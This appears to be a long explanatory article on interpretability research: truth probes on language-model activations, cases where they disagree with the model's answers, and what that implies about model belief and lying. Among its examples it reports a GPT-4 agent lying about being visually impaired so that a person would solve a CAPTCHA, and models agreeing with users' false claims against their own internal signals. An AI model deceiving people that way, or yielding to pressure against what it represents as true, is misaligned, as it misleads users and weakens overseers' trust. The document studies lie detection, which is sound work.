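# When a language model's answers and its internal truth signals disagree: what does it believe?

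## Two ways to find out what a language model takes to be true

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, and it can write an essay or answer a question by choosing likely pieces one after another. Many of its answers are factual claims, and researchers have two ways to find out whether the model takes such a claim to be true. They can question the model and see which answer it favors, or they can examine the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text and look for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones.

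The two methods sometimes disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that was asked "Is Sting a police officer?" and put a high probability on "yes". A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers picked "no". (Sting is a musician who sang in a band called The Police.) Whether the model believes that Sting is a police officer depends on what each method measures and on what a belief is.

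### From text to probabilities

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the standard design, called a transformer. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

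The numbers inside the layers are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million activations. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. Whatever they encode is a by-product of training the network to make good predictions.

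### Querying the model

Querying means asking the model a question and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose that after "Is Sting a police officer?" a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.36 and "no" 0.04, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other ways to begin a reply. "Yes" then has a 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90 share of the two probabilities. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a score of this form. Its prompt asks whether a statement is correct and offers the letter A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and the score is A's share of the two probabilities. From here on, the model's "answer" is whatever it asserts, or gives the highest probability to, when someone asks it a question.

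Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Are Language Models Rational?* and propose the same kind of ratio as a measure of how strongly a model believes something. They divide the total probability of all assenting replies ("yes", "sure", "yeah") by the total probability of all assenting and dissenting replies. They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that..." because how a model describes its certainty is distinct from how strongly it believes a claim.

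A query shows how a model answers one particular wording of a question. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template for each experiment, and they thought better prompts would probably have changed how often the model's answers conflicted with the classifier.

### Probing the activations

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations and gives the probability that a statement is true. To build one, Poulis and colleagues started with 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each sentence through the model and saved the activations at the closing full stop, since only the last token's vector can depend on the whole sentence. They then fitted the probe on 70% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. This process does not change the language model.

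Most truth probes are linear and have the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the true training statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

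A toy example with three activations and invented numbers shows how the probe reaches a verdict. Let the fitted weights be w = (1.2, 0.8, −0.6) and b = 0.1, and let "Sting is a police officer" produce the activations h = (0.5, −1.5, 1.0). Then w·h = 0.6 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −1.2. Adding b gives −1.1, and sigmoid(−1.1) is about 0.25, so the probe classifies the statement as false with 75% confidence. If "Sting is a musician" produces h = (1.5, 0.5, 0), the sum is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.3 and p is about 0.91, so the probe classifies it as true. The query score of 0.90 for "yes" makes the first case a probe-answer conflict, meaning that the probe's verdict on a statement contradicts the model's answer.

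Geometrically, a vector of 4,096 activations is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the weights w form an arrow in that space. The further a point lies along the arrow, the higher the probe's output. Researchers call an arrow a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation vector first and drop b, so their probe consists of the arrow alone.

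Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an even simpler method. They averaged the activations of the true statements and those of the false statements, and took the difference between the two averages as the truth direction. They worried that ordinary fitting, which looks for the best dividing line between the two sets of points, tilts that line to avoid any unrelated feature that overlaps with truth in the activations. The resulting direction may classify statements very well and still differ from the direction along which the model represents truth.

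### Decodable information and used information

An accurate probe shows at least that a simple classifier can recover the true/false distinction from the model's activations. Even this needs checking, because a classifier can memorize its training examples or rely on their wording. Belinkov (2021) reviews the usual safeguards in *Probing Classifiers*. One is a control task, in which the researcher trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measures how much better the real probe does.

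A truth probe might be detecting only differences in wording. To test this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. It scored 0.50, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained and tested on the same material, had reached 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2. Classifiers using only wording also scored close to chance on most of the other truth datasets, so the activations do carry some information about truth that the wording does not.

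In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one way a next-word predictor could come to encode truth. In their training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so telling the two apart helped to predict what came next. A one-layer transformer first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. The researchers found a supporting pattern in full-sized models, but the small model shows only that truth encoding can arise this way, and it may arise in other ways.

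None of this shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov points out that the language model and the probe are trained separately, for different tasks, and that the probe's accuracy leaves open whether the property it detects plays any part in the model's own predictions. Hofweber and colleagues compare this to learning about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, which is possible even though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

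The gap is clear in networks small enough to analyze in detail. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) deals with small transformers that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode three quantities from the activations: the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the last bracket still open. Removing the depth and distance signals barely affected performance, but cutting off access to the last open bracket made it collapse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in an image model, where changing certain activations flipped the output even though probes could recover little from them.

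### Interventions as a test of use

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a signal with an intervention, in which they change the signal and observe the output. They may add something to the activations, remove something from them, or replace them with activations saved from a different input, which is called activation patching.

Marks and Tegmark began by giving Llama-2 models a few labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence, in certain layers, pushed the models' output from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

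Next they added the truth direction to the activations of false statements. They scored true and false statements by the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over many statements, and measured the effect as the share of the gap between the two scores that the intervention closed. If true statements average +0.8 and false ones −0.8, and adding the direction raises the false ones to +0.4, it has closed 1.2 of a gap of 1.6, an effect of 0.75. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted in the ordinary way on the city sentences had an effect of 0.13, and the difference of averages from the same sentences had an effect of 0.77. The two were about equally accurate as classifiers, so in this model accuracy showed very little about how much the model used a direction. On the 70-billion-parameter model the effects were 0.55 and 0.58.

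An intervention can show that a signal affects a model's output without showing that the signal is about truth. Marks and Tegmark derived a direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely, with no factual content, and it had an effect of 0.70 on the smaller model. They suspect this is because the true statements in their test set were also the probable ones.

Later experiments more often show that models use their internal truth signals partially than that they clearly do or don't use them. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models questions about made-up worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt's evidence in about 97% of cases, while the models' yes/no answers were right about half the time. In a 7-billion-parameter model, erasing the relevant direction removed 96% of the difference between the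 model's outputs for a question and its reversed version, while erasing a random direction removed none of it, which suggests that the model uses the relevant direction. Yet pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the yes/no answers. Replacing all of one layer's activations with those from a matched question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but this is weak evidence about the direction because a whole layer contains far more information.

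In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe into parts. Using a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of many simpler features, they listed the features that weighed heavily in the probe and the features the model's output was sensitive to. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true/false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False" whatever the facts were, so the model became no more accurate. The study tested one model of modest size, which was instructed to answer deceptively, and the proportions may well differ elsewhere. Still, a single probe can evidently mix signals that affect the output with signals that do not.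 The extreme is the unused-signal case, in which a probe classifies statements accurately but altering the signal it detects changes nothing the model says or does.

### Why the question is about belief

We could report the query score, the probe's output and the intervention results without mentioning belief. People attribute beliefs to one another because it helps predict and explain behavior. If Anna believes the bridge is closed, she will take another road, and her belief explains the detour even if the bridge is open. For much the same reason, Hofweber and colleagues want to know whether language models have beliefs. If models do, we can use familiar tools to anticipate their behavior.

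Belief also separates lies from mistakes. To lie is to assert something you believe is false, and most accounts also require an intention to deceive. A false assertion that doesn't go against your beliefs is a mistake. Marks and Tegmark describe a test that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent running on its GPT-4 model persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The agent had written in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Without those notes, the false claim could have been taken for confusion. The difference matters because better information may correct a mistake, but a system that lies may already have the right information.

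Querying alone cannot make this distinction. Hofweber and colleagues say their measure captures "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that had learned to answer contrary to what it believes. Detecting a lie requires some independent evidence of what the model believes, and a truth probe is an obvious candidate.

When the answer and the probe conflict, as in the Sting case, which one, if either, gives the model's belief? If the probe does, then "yes" contradicts what the model believes and may be a lie. If the answer does, then "yes" is an honest error and the probe's signal was wrongly taken for the belief. Perhaps neither settles the matter, particularly since conflicts have several causes, including badly calibrated answers and pressure from a user.

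The answer depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have developed three main views. Representationalists think that believing something means having an inner state with that content that plays a certain causal role. Dispositionalists think it means being disposed to act, react and reason as people who believe it typically do. Interpretationists think a system has whatever beliefs we would attribute to it in the best overall rational explanation of its behavior.

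## How probes and answers come to disagree

The Sting question comes from the first systematic study of probe-answer conflicts. Earlier researchers had found truth probes slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some concluded that language models lie. Liu and colleagues doubted this, because a probe that is more accurate on average may not be more accurate on every question. The probe and the model both give probabilities, so either can be unsure. The team therefore looked at how confident each was when the two disagreed.

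### The 2023 experiment

The researchers tested two models, GPT2-XL from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes/no questions based on people's searches. SciQ has science exam questions, for which the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong one. CREAK has true and false claims written by volunteers and paid workers online. For each set, the researchers fitted a separate linear probe to the last token's activations in the final layer.

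| Accuracy (%) | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answer | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT2-XL, both combined | no gain | 79.7 | no gain |
| GPT-J, answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-J, both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in all six comparisons, by less than a point for GPT-J on BoolQ and by more than 20 points on CREAK. Some of that lead comes from its training on many labeled examples, since the model had to answer without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs, its answers became 6.9% more accurate than the original probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ.

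GPT-J's probes were also better calibrated than its answers. A well-calibrated source is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The probes were close to well calibrated on all three sets. The answers were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two.

### Three causes, sorted by confidence

Liu and colleagues call a conflict "confabulation" when the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives it 0.45. The probe's answer is then "no" every time. If the probe is well calibrated, "no" is correct on about 55 of the questions, so the probe scores 55% and the model 45%, even though the probe is close to undecided on every question. The disagreement comes from the model's overconfidence, not from a hidden truth that its answers contradict.

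In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model's answers do well on different questions. The researchers found this by mixing the two:

p(combined) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(answer)

The mixture gives the probe weight λ and the model's answer weight 1 − λ, with λ chosen using 500 questions kept out of the final test. If λ = 0.6, and the probe gives the correct option 0.45 while the model gives it 0.95, the mixture gives it 0.27 + 0.38 = 0.65 and corrects the probe's mistake. The mixture beat the probe in four of six cases. If the probe had already captured all the information the model used, adding the model's answers wouldn't have helped.

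The remaining class is "deception", in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier papers and say in a footnote that they don't mean to attribute any intention to the models. Deception in people involves some idea of what is in another person's mind, and they thought the models they studied lacked this. They describe this sort of conflict as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

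On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions between them were rare. CREAK had a significant number of confident contradictions, and the probe also made many errors there.

The accuracy and calibration results largely explain this. A well-calibrated probe's average confidence matches its accuracy, so a probe that is right 62% of the time on BoolQ can seldom be highly confident. On SciQ, both the probe and GPT-J's answers were right more than 80% of the time, so they usually agreed. Only CREAK combined a moderately accurate probe with answers no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues also had the strongest doubts about their single prompt template on CREAK, although the other wordings they tried made no striking difference. The prompt wording may therefore partly explain the result on CREAK, the only dataset that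 gave much support to claims of deception.

Both models were small by current standards, and the mix of conflicts varied so much between the three sets that it is a poor guide to other models or questions. Sorting conflicts by the confidence of the probe and of the answer has held up better than the proportions of each type.

### Measuring the gap in larger models

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and let them answer freely. They found that the signal about correctness is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On trivia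 questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe at the answer token reached 0.85, while the best method that used only the output probabilities reached 0.75.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* measured the gap between a model's activations and its answers by sampling 30 answers to each question and letting a probe choose one. This made little difference when the model was usually right. In some cases accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points when the model mostly gave wrong answers, alternated between a right and a wrong one, or gave more than ten different ones. On many of these questions the model had no settled answer, so a conflict with the probe hardly shows that it confidently asserted something false. The questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer come closer to that. The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of task. Outside their training material, they rarely did better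 than the model's output probabilities at predicting whether an answer was correct.

Accuracy alone can't show how much more a model encodes than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined the gap by ranking. They took a question, a list of plausible answers and some method of scoring them, and formed every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge according to that method is

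K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its activations gives a higher K, averaged over many questions, than any method that uses only its output probabilities. One example, from Gemma 2 9B, is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

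| Candidate | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

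The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. But it gives none of the candidates a score above 0.5, so as a true/false classifier with the usual cut-off, it would reject the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. The perfect ranking shows that the activations contain information that favors Volvo, but we would need a further argument to conclude that the model takes "Volvo Buses" to be true.

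Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawing 1,000 answers to each question. The probe had the highest K, the share of pairs of right and wrong answers ranked correctly, for every model and every type of question. On average its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries. The researchers used only one wording of each question and three output-based methods, so a better way of asking might have narrowed the gap.

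### Knowledge lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether a proposed conclusion followed from a set of premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. Half of the conclusions did, and the rest differed from a correct conclusion by one change, such as a negation. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe tested on logical structures it hadn't seen in training told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

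They then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". When the model has to choose between the two words, it says "yes" if the margin is above zero. The margins were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89, but all of them were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The margins mostly separated valid from invalid conclusions, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving it from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect. It barely changed how the margins ranked the conclusions, but it lowered the margins so that about half fell below zero.

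The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Even so, on the 82 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe recovered the right verdict 63% of the time. The misplaced cut-off was already there in the smallest model before its developers trained it to follow instructions and please users, so this training didn't create it.

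GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK may have had a similar cause, since a model that gives nearly every claim the same verdict will score about 50% if half of the claims are true. Liu and colleagues didn't test this. But a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' study, because their measure ranks answers to the same question against one another, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. The tasks were also very different, since checking whether a conclusion follows from premises in the prompt doesn't require remembering obscure facts.

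Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are uninformative. In the first, the margin separates true claims from false ones but the cut-off is misplaced, as above. In the second, the activations separate them but the margin doesn't, and this is the only case they regard as real concealment. In the third, neither separates them. To check that their method could detect the third situation, they had the model follow an ant's moves around a grid and judge a claim about where it ended up. On longer paths, the probe and the margin both did little better than chance.

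Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report something closer to concealment. They found one group of directions in the activations that carries the correct answer and another that determines which option the model picks. Aligning the two while the model was running reduced the gap between knowledge and prediction. Their results and those of Villuri and colleagues can both be right, because the fault may lie in different places for different models and tasks.

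When models write their answers freely, visible features of the text can also predict correctness better than probes do. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves. In a 4-billion-parameter model, ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, against 0.82 for probes. These models usually failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short answers to trivia questions have fewer visible signs of error, so the result may not apply to the study by Orgad and colleagues.

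### Misconceptions, concealment and failures of recall

On ordinary questions, there is often little gap between asking a model whether an answer is true and reading its activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2-7B. On three standard question sets, asking gave AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as reading activations. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, asking gave 0.48 and reading activations gave 0.93. The paper's explanation is that the model believes the misconception and confidently asserts it, so its output reveals "the belief rather than its correctness".

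Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, instead describes conflicts as models answering against what they internally know. He adapted a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. His version gives a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from the activations which one it recognizes as correct. Across eight models it identified the right candidate with 70% to 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The score stayed high when models hid an answer they knew. When researchers had removed the knowledge by further training, the score dropped to the level of questions whose answers the models had never known. The method can therefore distinguish hiding an answer from not knowing it, at least in these tests. Whether the recognized answer counts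 as the model's belief is a separate question, and the two papers answer it in opposite ways.

A probe may also succeed largely by detecting something that any capable model represents about a question, such as its difficulty, rather than a particular model's view of the fact. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly, once from its own activations and once from those of a different model given the same questions. The model's own activations gave almost no advantage. They were about 5% better on factual questions, and only when the analysis was limited to questions on which the models' performance differed.

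Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the largest commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the gap from answers alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it, more often than not, after reading the passage that led up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

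GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to meet the stricter standard for about a quarter to a third of them. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right question would bring out some of the knowledge that probes find. If so, part of the disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is a disagreement between the model's answers to different questions.

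A probe's output can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's activations at its first answer and then left the probe unchanged. After the user spoke again, the probe's output followed the answer the model kept. Because an internal signal can change along with what the model says, it doesn't always provide an independent check.

### Three test cases

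The sections that follow return to three cases, which differ in how the conflict arises and in what the internal signal does.

In the Sting case, a small model's confident "yes" conflicts with the probe's "no". Nobody has told the model to say anything false or pressured it to agree, and nobody has tested whether it uses the signal that the probe reads. The type of conflict depends on the probe's confidence. If the probe gives "no" a probability of 55%, the paper classes the conflict as confabulation, and at 97% it classes it as "deception". The paper reports only that the probe finds "no" more likely in this example, so an account of belief has to cover both possibilities.

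In the pressured-agreement case, a model answers a question correctly but then agrees with a user who gets the same fact wrong. For example, it says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but when a user claims that it is Sydney, the model agrees, even though an internal signal marks the claim as false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports this pattern in twelve models and traces it to a small set of components. Here the evidence that the model has the right information doesn't depend on a probe, because the model gives the correct answer without pressure from a user.

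Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a result close to the unused-signal case in Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. On 18 of the 25 facts they tested, the model went along with a falsehood when the question took it for granted while asking about something else. A truth probe they trained on 640 other prompts was 77% accurate at the tenth of the model's 32 layers. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored none of the correct answers, and removing a random direction also restored none. Removing the direction linked to the false answer's word restored 11 of 25.

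This is weaker evidence than it looks, because erasing a signal about truth is an odd way to try to make a model more truthful. Strengthening it would have been a more natural test. The test case assumes a cleaner result, in which the probe is highly accurate and the model's words and actions stay the same whether researchers remove, strengthen or reverse the signal.

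## What a truth probe may be detecting instead of truth

A truth probe learns whatever best separates the statements that researchers labeled true from the ones they labeled false. Properties other than truth may separate the two groups just as well. Suppose most people believe every true statement in the training set and reject every false one. A probe that detects only how many people believe a statement would classify that set perfectly, but it would also classify popular myths as true.

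In the Sting case, a probe could output "no" because "Sting is a police officer" is false, or because few people believe it, few texts say it, or anyone labeling data would reject it. We have to rule out the last three explanations before we can treat the "no" as evidence that the model represents the claim as false.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists eleven properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data can exclude them all. Researchers can train and test probes only on statements they can label with confidence, so they must leave out claims such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". That leaves mostly statements about plain, checkable facts, where what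 is true matches what textbooks assert and what most people believe.

### Two early methods and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods that researchers had proposed for reading a model's beliefs. In one, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on a model's activations for true and false statements about five of six topics, then tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and added statements about capitals. On topics the probes hadn't seen, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

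They then inserted "not" into statements from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges below cover the three layers they probed.

| Accuracy (%) | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated statements, probe trained on other topics without negations | 37–41 | 43–56 |
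| Negated statements, probe also trained on the affirmative versions and on negations from the other topic | 53–60 | 57–63 |

Five of the six scores in the middle row are below chance. Even the probes in the bottom row, which were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement, did little better than chance.

Burns and colleagues (2022) had designed the other method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), to work without labels. It takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give the two members of each pair probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far from 0.5. The probe minimizes

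loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is its output for the affirmative statement and p⁻ its output for the negation. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. A probe that gives 0.97 to every affirmative statement and 0.03 to every negation has a loss of 0.0009, although it is right only half the time.

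The probes in the Levinstein and Herrmann test did almost exactly this. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negations 0.035, and they were 55% accurate. Burns and colleagues had tried to hide the grammatical difference by rescaling each group's activations separately, but this didn't help here. The test used short sentences and one model, whereas Burns and colleagues had often reached accuracies above 80% with longer, more structured pairs. A better way of rescaling might therefore make the method work for simple sentences.

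Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no such repair would be enough. A probe that detects common belief can satisfy the formula as well as one that detects truth, because the probability that most people believe a claim and the probability that they don't also add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found a similar failure in practice. When the text included a character with an implicit opinion, CCS and related methods sometimes learned to predict that opinion.

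These results also complicate sorting conflicts by the probe's confidence, because that confidence may not be the model's. CCS pushes its outputs toward 0 or 1 whatever the model represents, so a confident verdict from a CCS probe is not evidence that the model is confident. Probes trained on labels have a subtler problem, which Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster can do very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the resulting forecasts aren't the uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe may assign 97% confidence to a verdict and be well calibrated, even though nothing in the model functions as 97% confidence.

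### A general direction and one that flips

A probe that scores well below 50% on a yes/no task has found a real signal and is reading it backwards. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the reversal to two directions in the activations. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, the sides swap for negated statements. Their model of a statement's activations is

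a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation vector for statements of the same topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

In a toy version, we subtract the average and describe each statement by two numbers, its positions along the general and polarity-sensitive directions. The general signal has size 1 and the polarity-sensitive signal has size 2.

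| Statement | Type | Activation | Score, weights (1, 2) | Score, weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true, affirmative | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | false, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true, negated | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false, negated | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

A positive score means "true". The probe with weights (1, 2) classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Training only on affirmative statements would produce these weights, because the average true activation minus the average false one is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). If the training set also includes negated statements, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference points along the general direction alone.

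Suppose a model correctly answers that Paris is not in Australia. The probe trained on affirmative statements gives −3, or "false", which is a probe-answer conflict. If the model wrongly accepts "Paris is not in France", the probe gives 3, or "true", which matches the answer. On negated statements, this probe's output therefore conflicts with every correct answer and matches every wrong one, so anyone who treated it as the model's beliefs would mistake the correct answers for lies.

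Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-sensitive directions from five topics and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for each topic. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with or without "not". The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. The researchers then built a classifier from the general direction and a separate signal for whether a statement is negated. On unseen topics it was 94% accurate, compared with 95% for an ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. So for plain facts, most of the improvement comes from including negated statements in the training data.

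They tested their classifier and the ordinary probe on a model's replies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and sorted the replies by hand. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their classifier was 94% accurate and the ordinary probe 79%. The sample is small and comes from one model, but neither classifier was trained on anything like these scenarios.

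Signals other than the two directions also correlate with truth. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Part of what a probe learns from statements about cities is therefore specific to cities.

### How far truth directions generalize

How well a probe handles negations can depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues compared the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Probes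 fitted to affirmative city sentences at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions, but probes from the middle layers handled the negations well.

The toy example shows why. If the general signal has size 2 and the polarity-sensitive signal has size 1, training on affirmative statements gives the weights (2, 1). A true negated statement then has the activation (2, −1) and the score 4 − 1 = 3, so the probe correctly labels it true. The same model would appear to contradict itself on every negated statement if someone probed an early layer, but on almost none if they probed a later one.

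*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that probes' failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. It found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement and less well to broad exam and trivia questions. Poulis and colleagues suspected that the questions' difficulty was the reason and tested this with sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on such sentences had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version, which the model can solve without counting, got only 0.57. Probes trained on one-step sums also did poorly on sums with two or three steps. The harder tasks have longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

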